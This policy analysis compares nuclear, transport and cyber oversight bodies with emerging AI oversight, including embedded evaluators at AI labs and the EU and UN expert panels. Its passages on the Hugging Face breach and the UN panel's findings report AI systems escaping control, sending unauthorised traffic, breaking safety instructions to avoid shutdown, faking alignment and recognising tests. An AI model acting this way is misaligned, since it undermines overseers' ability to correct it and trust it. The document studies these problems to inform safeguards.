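Five commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, run the NRC. They serve staggered five-year terms, with one ending each year, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The 1974 Act allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules were meant to stop a new president from replacing the whole commission at once.

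The NRC's commissioners make binding policy and delegate most of the work to staff. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), nearly 3,000 employees oversee 54 nuclear power plants. Staff engineers review each application. Panels called Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards hold hearings where people who would be affected by a plant can contest its licence, and the commissioners decide appeals. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can take the matter to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. The NRC covers only American facilities, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material in many countries.

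Applicants must show that a large-scale core meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years, and must have emergency plans before a commercial plant can operate. Engineers can now attempt this calculation because decades of operating records let them estimate how often each component fails, but AI developers have no comparable method.

The safety committee survived the split and now advises the NRC. The law requires it to advise on the "hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on proposed safety standards, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Its members give a second opinion on the staff's work, and the commissioners then decide.

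### The charge that licensing causes delay

In an executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies went on to complete. Of the reactors the NRC has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. Trump argued that charging applicants by the hour rewards slow reviews, and that guarding against remote risks ignores the harm, such as pollution, from other sources of energy. The second argument is stronger, because the public will blame a regulator for an accident at a plant it licensed, but seldom for the pollution from a coal plant that a reactor could have replaced.

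The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether to approve a new reactor and at most a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. It also told the NRC to include "facilitating nuclear power" in its mission, citing a law Congress passed in 2024. Unlike the AEC, the NRC does not build or fund reactors, but it must again weigh the benefits of an industry whose safety it judges.

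Utilities also cancelled reactors because building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, so the figures in the order do not show how much of the decline in construction was the regulator's fault.

Another reply is that quick reviews may miss things. At a 2026 Senate hearing, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that changes under the 2024 law had saved about $6 million and 30 full-time posts in licensing. The committee's chair, Senator Shelley Moore Capito, said the agency's work was ahead of schedule. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned that the NRC could keep up this pace only because it was handling applications almost one at a time, and he was unsure that it had the skills to review some advanced designs, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. In a September letter,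 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had assessed how revising 47 regulations would, in combination, affect safety, independent oversight and public confidence.

The NRC could evidently work faster than it had. It will be unclear whether it can do so without missing faults until the reactors it is now reviewing have run for some years. Even an 18-month review would be too slow for most AI models, so an AGI commission would probably have to approve a developer's safety methods in advance and save long reviews for systems that differ greatly from earlier ones.

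### Fewer advisers and a dismissed commissioner

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the NRC's senior Democrat. Trump had appointed him in 2020, and the Senate had since confirmed him for another term. No president had removed a sitting NRC commissioner before, according to S&P Global. By January 2026 the NRC had a new chair and a full set of commissioners again, but ten of its director-level posts had no permanent holder, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026).

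The executive order also directed the NRC to cut the safety committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the law requires. On 17 November 2026, the NRC published a rule to do this, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule sets a minimum of seven members, where the law allows up to 15 and the committee had worked with nine over the past year. It also ends the automatic referral of licence renewals to the committee, its three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research, and its right to propose a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

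Nieh said the change would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most", on novel and safety-significant issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported the change.

The 1957 law protected only part of the committee's work from the cuts. The president could direct the NRC to remove duties the agency had added by regulation, including its duty to respond to the committee's proposals, but could not remove the reviews that Congress had written into the Act. British ministers, by contrast, could close the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution without a vote. The statute for an AGI commission should therefore set out the commission's most important functions and any duty to respond to it.

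### Trump v. Slaughter

Trump had also dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump cited none of these, and one of the dismissed members, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the restriction on removing commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise that power must be removable at will. The FTC exercises it by making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from removal at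 will and had become the legal basis for independent agencies.

The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The NRC issues binding rules and decides on licences, so its commissioners are very likely among them. On the same day, the Court upheld protections for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack.

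Congress can therefore no longer expect to protect the members of an American AGI commission from dismissal by the president if the commission licenses developers. It might still be able to protect the members of a purely advisory body, because the Court left open whether members of agencies that exercise no executive power can have such protection. Limiting how many members can belong to one party would not help much by itself, since a president could dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

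As partial substitutes, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority for an agency to act, so that members from the president's party could not act alone. Either rule would slow the agency and could paralyse it. If an AGI commission were paralysed, developers who needed a licence before training a model could not get one, whereas developers who were free to proceed until ordered to halt could continue. The ruling is thus a reason to prefer licensing to a power to halt, at least for the most dangerous work.

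### A board for a centralised AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a case in which the US government takes over AGI development and runs it as a single project. The government would then be both developer and overseer, much as the Atomic Energy Commission was. As a remedy, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board that Congress would empower to stop the project from taking its riskiest steps.

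The AGI board's main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The department must give the safety board access and respond to its recommendations, but need not accept them. The AGI board would have binding authority, which makes it closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

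The project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough, at several points:

1. before training a new model
2. after the main training, but before further training to refine the model
3. before using the model inside the project, for example to speed up research
4. before giving it access to more systems, data or computing power

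A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. A simple majority could settle reversible matters, such as a change in reporting rules. The board would judge only technical safety, leaving decisions about strategy and diplomacy to others. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that engineers may be unable to make a sound safety case for very advanced models before training them, in which case the project would probably have to pause.

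Choosing members would be harder than for nuclear safety, where engineers broadly agree on what counts as expertise. AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, and those who had rated the risk differently from those who had not. A strong publication record in machine learning would therefore be a poor test of expertise. The proposal is instead to look for candidates in government testing bodies and independent safety organisations, and to assess them on their understanding of how AI could escape control or enable extreme misuse.

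This test is more relevant, but people who study catastrophic risk may have entered the field because they already worried about it. Critics could fairly say that choosing members this way partly decides the argument before the board meets. A looser test would let a president appoint people who had never taken the risk seriously. One compromise would be to require every member to know the subject but deliberately appoint people who disagree about the danger. The reactor committee took this approach in 1956, when Brooks and more cautious colleagues disagreed about the danger but agreed on what the AEC needed to find out.

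The proposal appeared nine months before the *Slaughter* ruling. A president who wanted the project to move faster could now probably dismiss members who voted against the next training run. The statute would therefore have to bar the project from proceeding while too few members remained to approve it.

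## Boards that investigate accidents and publish findings

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why crashes happen, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot refuse a licence or ground an aircraft. By its own count, the recipients adopt most of its recommendations. In 2022 the US government started a similar board for cyberattacks, and a new administration dismissed all its members three years later. AI has no equivalent, though in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators on terms the companies had negotiated themselves.

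### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes and enforces the safety rules for American aviation. A crash may expose a fault in those rules or in how inspectors applied them, and if the agency investigated it, it would be judging its own work. The board also has a legal right to evidence, so an airline cannot choose which records the board's investigators see.

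American law limits the use of the board's findings in court. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove the cause with other evidence. People involved in an accident, such as mechanics, are more likely to admit mistakes to investigators if the report cannot be used to decide a claim for damages. However, victims cannot rely in court on what may be the most authoritative account of the accident.

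AI developers already face this kind of litigation. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit has good reason to tell an investigator as little as possible, unless the law both compels it to answer and limits how others can use the answers.

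### How the board counts adopted recommendations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can recommend a change at any point in an investigation, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. It then monitors each recommendation until it closes the file, usually several years later. It has issued more than 15,500 recommendations since 1967.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives a rate of 80.5 per cent for 1988 and 82.2 per cent for 2008. The rate changed so little between those years that the figures are probably cumulative, not separate results for each year.

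The board decides what counts as acceptance. Under the definitions in NTSB's *Status Explanation*, a recommendation stays open until the recipient has done enough for the board to close it, and the board grades the outcome. NTSB (2019) announced eight closures in July, including four acceptable actions, one acceptable alternative, one action that went further than the board had asked, and one unacceptable action.

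This is a better measure than counting promises because a recipient must act to earn a good grade. But the board is grading responses to its own advice. If the rate covers only closed recommendations, as the grading suggests, a recipient can stall for years without lowering it.

The rate is also hard to compare fairly with the Climate Change Committee's much lower one. Researchers took that rate from ministers' written replies to proposals that were often politically difficult, whereas few airlines or regulators want to defend leaving a known cause of crashes in place.

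An AI board would probably do worse than the NTSB. Hundreds of aircraft of the same type often share a fault, so a fix remains useful for decades. Even the developer may not know why a model misbehaved, and may have replaced it before the board could close its first recommendation.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Joe Biden established the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*, and it started work the following year. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its members were government officials and private experts. The industry members understood how companies defend their networks, but they could also end up judging a competitor or a customer.

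The board had no subpoena power, so it could not compel testimony or documents. It relied on companies that had just been embarrassed by an attack to explain how the attack had happened. According to Gizmodo, its early subjects included the Log4Shell flaw in widely used software, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 compromise of Microsoft Exchange mailboxes.

The board's 2024 report on Microsoft concluded that the intrusion, by hackers linked to China, had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The report is evidence that a board without subpoena power can still criticise a powerful company, but Microsoft had cooperated with the review, so it doesn't show what the board could have learned from a company that refused.

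On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) quotes the memo, which cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and invited the former members to reapply. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that the board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese-linked hackers who had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies.

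In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former adviser to two other Department of Homeland Security committees predicted that the dismissed members' replacements would tell the department what it wanted to hear. The immediate damage was that the board had no members left to finish an investigation.

### What a statute protects

The memo removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board without abolishing the board or citing any error in its work. One official could do this because the board existed only by executive order, whereas the NTSB exists by act of Congress.

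A statute can grant a board powers that an executive order cannot. A president has no general authority to make private companies hand over evidence to a new board, or to tell courts which findings they may admit. The National Transportation Safety Board's access to evidence and the legal limits on using its findings depend on legislation.

Individual members have less protection. An AI board that only investigated and recommended would have a stronger case for exemption from the *Slaughter* ruling than a licensing authority would, although a power to compel evidence might weaken that case. Its statute should therefore require permanent staff to continue open investigations while seats are vacant.

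### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI's nearest equivalent to a crash investigation followed the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another nonprofit examined what OpenAI's models had done. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The material was so extensive that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

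That September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic started in October with six people from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the six have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

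METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs permission to publish.

In November OpenAI announced four arrangements, all narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

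- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the main question as whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader study.
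- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The blogger thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

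Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but the public will not. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is probably the most damaging restriction, because outsiders have no other way to examine those models, and the Hugging Face breach began during internal training and testing.

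Critics also objected to the limits on talking to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

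The evaluators' funding varies too. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and Transluce is unpaid for its pilot. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better.

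These arrangements let outsiders see far more than published safety reports do, and METR's terms at Anthropic are fairly close to what an investigation board would want. But an AI company can choose its investigators and negotiate what they may publish, which an airline cannot do after a crash. No law requires the company to renew an agreement after a critical report.

### The "Who Can Say No?" proposal

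*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) argued that embedded evaluators lack three things that make bank supervisors effective: pay that the supervised firm does not control, the ability to escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and, at the top, the power to act. The paper's eventual goal is to have supervisors inside AI laboratories who can halt certain actions, first under contract and later by law.

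As a much smaller first step, they want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer counts only if it contains four things:

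1. the name of a person who owns the decision, not a committee or job title
2. the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so
3. a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them
4. a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or an admission that neither has happened

OpenAI could probably meet the fourth requirement by citing its two-week halt to one kind of training in the summer of 2026, but it would still have to name the person who could order the next halt.

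A small independent body would judge the answers and publish its reasons. Its five to seven members would come from AI safety research, institutional investment, law or supervision, an industry that uses AI, and a field with long experience of accountability, such as public health. They would choose their own chair, and no laboratory or fund being judged could have a seat. The body would not inspect models or certify them as safe.

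Under the proposal, the criteria for independence are who can remove members and who pays them. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Their pay would come from a pooled levy on participating laboratories and investors, with no contributor supplying more than 20 per cent. The Cyber Safety Review Board would not have met the first criterion, because one official could remove all its members.

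The body would also have a sunset clause requiring it to dissolve, and say so, if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years. This would prevent it from surviving as an empty formality, but it would also let the organisations under judgement end it by all refusing to take part, and those with the worst answers would have the most reason to refuse.

As a private foundation, the body would be safe from a minister's memo, but it would have no right to evidence. It could reject a vague answer more easily than a false one. A statutory commission could apply the same four requirements more forcefully, because the law could oblige developers to answer and penalise them for lying. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, but anyone could apply the requirements without buying one.

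### Publicity and irreversible harm

Publishing findings after an accident works in aviation because people can still make the next flight safer. Some AI accidents might not leave that chance. If a developer released a dangerous model and people copied it widely, or if a system escaped human control, even an excellent report on the causes would come too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and define control as more than the ability to warn, audit or publish. They hold that people control an irreversible decision only if someone can intervene beforehand.

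One reply is that serious accidents often follow smaller ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A board that investigated near misses and could make recommendations before an investigation ended might shorten such delays. But it might miss the same signs that engineers with full access missed, and a more capable system might give less warning.

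A board can also publish its findings before the decision, an approach Congress used in 1957 when it made the reactor safety committee's advice on licences public. A critical finding published before a model's release would give customers, investors and legislators time to object. But they would have to act quickly, and the developer might release the model anyway for fear that a rival would go ahead. OpenAI's right to request redactions, and its ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models, make such early warnings harder.

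A regulator with the power to halt an activity may not use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concern for years, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, but it never took the most drastic step before the bank collapsed in 2023. Publishing warnings at least makes such inaction visible and gives a hesitant regulator a reason to act.

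The objection is still right about the most dangerous steps. A developer should need permission before taking a step that nobody could reverse, and a board that only publishes findings cannot refuse permission. But a licensing authority would need regular findings about near misses to decide which steps are that dangerous. The investigators should be separate from the authority, as the NTSB is from the aviation regulator, because after an accident at a licensed developer they would have to ask whether the authority should have granted the licence.

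## The expert panels on AI of the European Union and the United Nations

In 2026 the European Union and the United Nations each appointed a standing panel of AI experts. The EU panel advises a regulator that can fine developers, and it can formally warn that regulator about a particular model. The UN panel reviews research for governments but is not allowed to tell them which policies to adopt. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, sits on both.

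### How the EU chose its experts

The EU's AI Act covers particular uses of AI as well as general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the rules for companies that provide these models. The Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the office, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works.

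The European Commission took applications for the EU's scientific panel on AI in summer 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It appointed 60 people, the most the regulation allows. The Commission must look for expertise in AI or its effects, and where suitable candidates apply, it must take between one and three people from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. Most members work in academia, and the panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the European Commission.

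During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests that also covers close relatives, and update it when their circumstances change. The ban covers only current ties, so someone who left a frontier developer last month could join. The British embryo authority is stricter about its chair, who must never have worked in the field. The looser rule is probably right for a panel that needs people who know how the newest models work. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research may be harder to classify, because they have agreements with the companies they study.

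The panel is more independent of industry than of the Commission. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on their recommendation, and supplies the secretariat. It can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. The regulation does not list unwelcome opinions as grounds for dismissal, but the Commission could decline to renew a critic's term. It pays experts only for tasks the AI Office requested, so members who drafted a warning on their own initiative would apparently not be paid for that work.

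### The qualified alert

The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The process has six steps.

1. The panel needs a reason for suspicion. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, it must suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation but has equivalent capabilities or impact.
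2. The panel can look for evidence, but it cannot demand any from a developer. With the backing of a third of the members, the expert leading a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents. The office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must explain a refusal. Only the lead expert and two colleagues may see what the developer hands over.
3. A majority of all the members, at least 31 of the 60, must vote for the alert.
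4. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, with its reasons, the relevant facts and the provider's contact details.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
6. Before acting, the office informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

The standard of evidence is low, which suits a field where proof may arrive too late. The voting rule is more demanding. An absence has the same effect as a vote against, and 20 experts who were alarmed enough to request documents could not issue an alert on their own. The Commission requires a majority because an alert could have serious consequences for a company. That is fair, but a smaller group could at least have the right to send the AI Office a dissenting opinion and get an answer.

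Two weeks is a short deadline by the standards of the bodies described so far. British ministers, for example, have until October to answer a climate report they receive in June. But the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can suspend the deadline by asking for more information.

The AI Office must explain why it has refused a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it has closed an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but the regulation does not list alerts among the documents to be published. The office could therefore reject a warning from most of the panel without the public ever learning of it. American reactor advisers were in a similar position until Congress made their reports public in 1957. The AI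 Office could disclose that it had received an alert and what it decided without releasing the technical details.

The Act itself creates the panel, so the Commission could not abolish it without new legislation. The voting rule and the deadlines are less protected because they are in an implementing regulation that the Commission can revise without a vote in the European Parliament.

### What the AI Office can do about a model

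After an alert, the AI Office can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint panel members to test it, and ask the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

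The rules for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes a technology executive, Edwin Weijdema, who expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

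On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set asked about the safety and security of models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Developers have to answer these requests and risk a fine if their answers are false or incomplete, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The EU therefore has a legal right to information, which the British AI Security Institute does not have.

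The AI Office also accepts anonymous reports from people who work for or with model developers. A secure inbox lets its staff ask follow-up questions without learning who the source is. Such reports could contain information that a formal request missed, but the panel sees them only if the office passes them on.

The Commission has not announced any qualified alert, and none appears on its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, more than two months after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, to discuss loss of control, the monitoring of models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The AI Office did not need an alert to start asking questions in August, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the panel failed. But without one, nobody outside the Commission can yet judge how the office treats an unwelcome warning.

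The AI Office may be reluctant to act against the largest developers, most of which are American. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its powers early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, wanted it to focus on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. A public alert from 31 or more independent experts would make it harder for the Commission to give in to American pressure, which is another reason to publish alerts.

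The EU's powers also have a geographical limit. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, the developer could still run it in its laboratories in California. A ban on European sales would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, for example.

### The UN's panel of 40

*Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), a report by an advisory group convened by United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres, recommended an international scientific panel on AI. Governments agreed to create one later that month in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, according to the panel.

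The panel drew more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). Guterres nominated 19 women and 21 men, according to *UN is forming AI expert commission* (Aliyeva, 2026), and the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 for three years. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

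Under the independence rules described in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), members serve as individuals and promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. General UN regulations on the conduct of outside experts also apply to them. Unlike the EU's rules, which deal with employment, these deal with instructions, so a scientist on a technology company's payroll could keep the promise and still hesitate to write something that would damage the company. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain support the panel's work, as does the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. The editors who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, which should limit the influence of UN officials.

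The panel can issue short briefs on urgent subjects, and must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. This restriction lets scientists from rival countries work together without agreeing on what their governments should do. In practice, the line between informing policy and prescribing it is loose. The preliminary report compares AI unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which are independently tested, and calls for better ways to measure human oversight. A reader could easily infer that governments should require independent testing of AI. But the panel could not recommend a licensing authority or say which existing regulator had failed.

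The resolution also excludes military AI, so the panel could not assess a government's secret military AGI project, however dangerous it was.

### Findings on loss of control

The preliminary report covers subjects from farming to child safety, but the panel gave prominence to loss of control. The panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and it found growing evidence that some already break them. In laboratory tests, for example, systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

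The panel gave several reasons why the danger may grow.

- Developers are giving agents more freedom to act, so a failure can do more before anyone notices it.
- Existing safeguards do not reliably detect a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, pursues hidden goals or recognises a test.
- Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would leave people less time to understand each new system.
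- Putting a person at the end of an automated process does not necessarily make it safer. Nobody has turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure.

The panel also found that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can either act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late. These points support giving an AGI commission legal powers to obtain information and letting it act on suspicion, as the EU's alert does.

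The panel was reviewing other people's studies, and a model's behaviour in a staged test may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. The Hugging Face breach weakened that objection within weeks of the report's publication, because it happened on real systems. In September the panel published its first brief, which concluded that the breach gave no assurance that people could reliably keep AI agents under control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief appeared about two months after the breach became public, far sooner than the next annual report, and this speed suggests that the power to issue briefs is worth copying.

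### The Geneva dialogue

The UN created the panel to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new meeting of governments that first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel first met in March and released its report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Delegates therefore had less than a week to study the report before the dialogue. The panel was due to present its findings there, and more than 30 of its members planned to attend, according to the United Nations (2026).

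The panel has said it will take the dialogue's conclusions into account and accept new tasks from governments. This gives governments some influence over what the panel studies next, but the mandate does not require them to respond to its existing findings. The panel's warning may still have had some effect. On the day of the September brief, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, and Guterres noted a call to explore a new international institution. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had led the work on the declaration, so the panel's warning was at most part of the reason for it.

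### The climate panel as a model

The 2024 advisory group took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a precedent. It hoped the AI panel would inform the Geneva dialogue much as the IPCC informs the annual UN climate conference.

The IPCC, which two UN bodies founded in 1988, reviews published studies and does no research of its own. Scientists from many countries write its reports, which can run to thousands of pages. Government delegates must then agree on the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists make sure it still matches the full report. This gives the summary unusual authority, because a government that has accepted every sentence cannot easily dismiss the science when negotiations begin.

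The process is slow, and a full round of reports takes five to seven years. It can also soften the findings. In 2014, for instance, some governments feared that figures grouping countries' emissions by income would be used against them in negotiations, so delegates removed the figures from a summary. The full report, which far fewer people read, kept the material.

The AI panel did not copy this step. It had full discretion over the content of its preliminary report, which represents a broad consensus of its members, not of governments. This is partly why it could finish the report in about three months. The disadvantage is that a government can ignore the report without contradicting anything it has signed.

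For AI this is probably the better choice, because the evidence goes out of date quickly. Approval by consensus would also give a veto to the United States, which is home to many of the leading developers and argued against creating the panel. Requiring governments to respond to the findings could provide some of the benefit of consensus approval. Each government would have to say publicly which findings it disputed and why, but could not edit the findings first.

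### Does the UN panel neglect AGI?

*The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer, argued in April that the panel would miss the most urgent problem. It described AGI as a different kind of danger from today's AI and called Bengio the panel's only expert on it. It preferred the work of a separate group of experts, convened by a council of former General Assembly presidents, which wants a UN agency for AGI. Failing that, it said, the UN panel should make AGI its main subject and have Bengio start a working group on it.

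The July report partly supports this, since it mentions AGI only in a list of terms that people have used for AI. But the panel discussed at length many of the dangers people fear from AGI, including deception, self-improvement and loss of control, which it could do without deciding whether any system counted as AGI.

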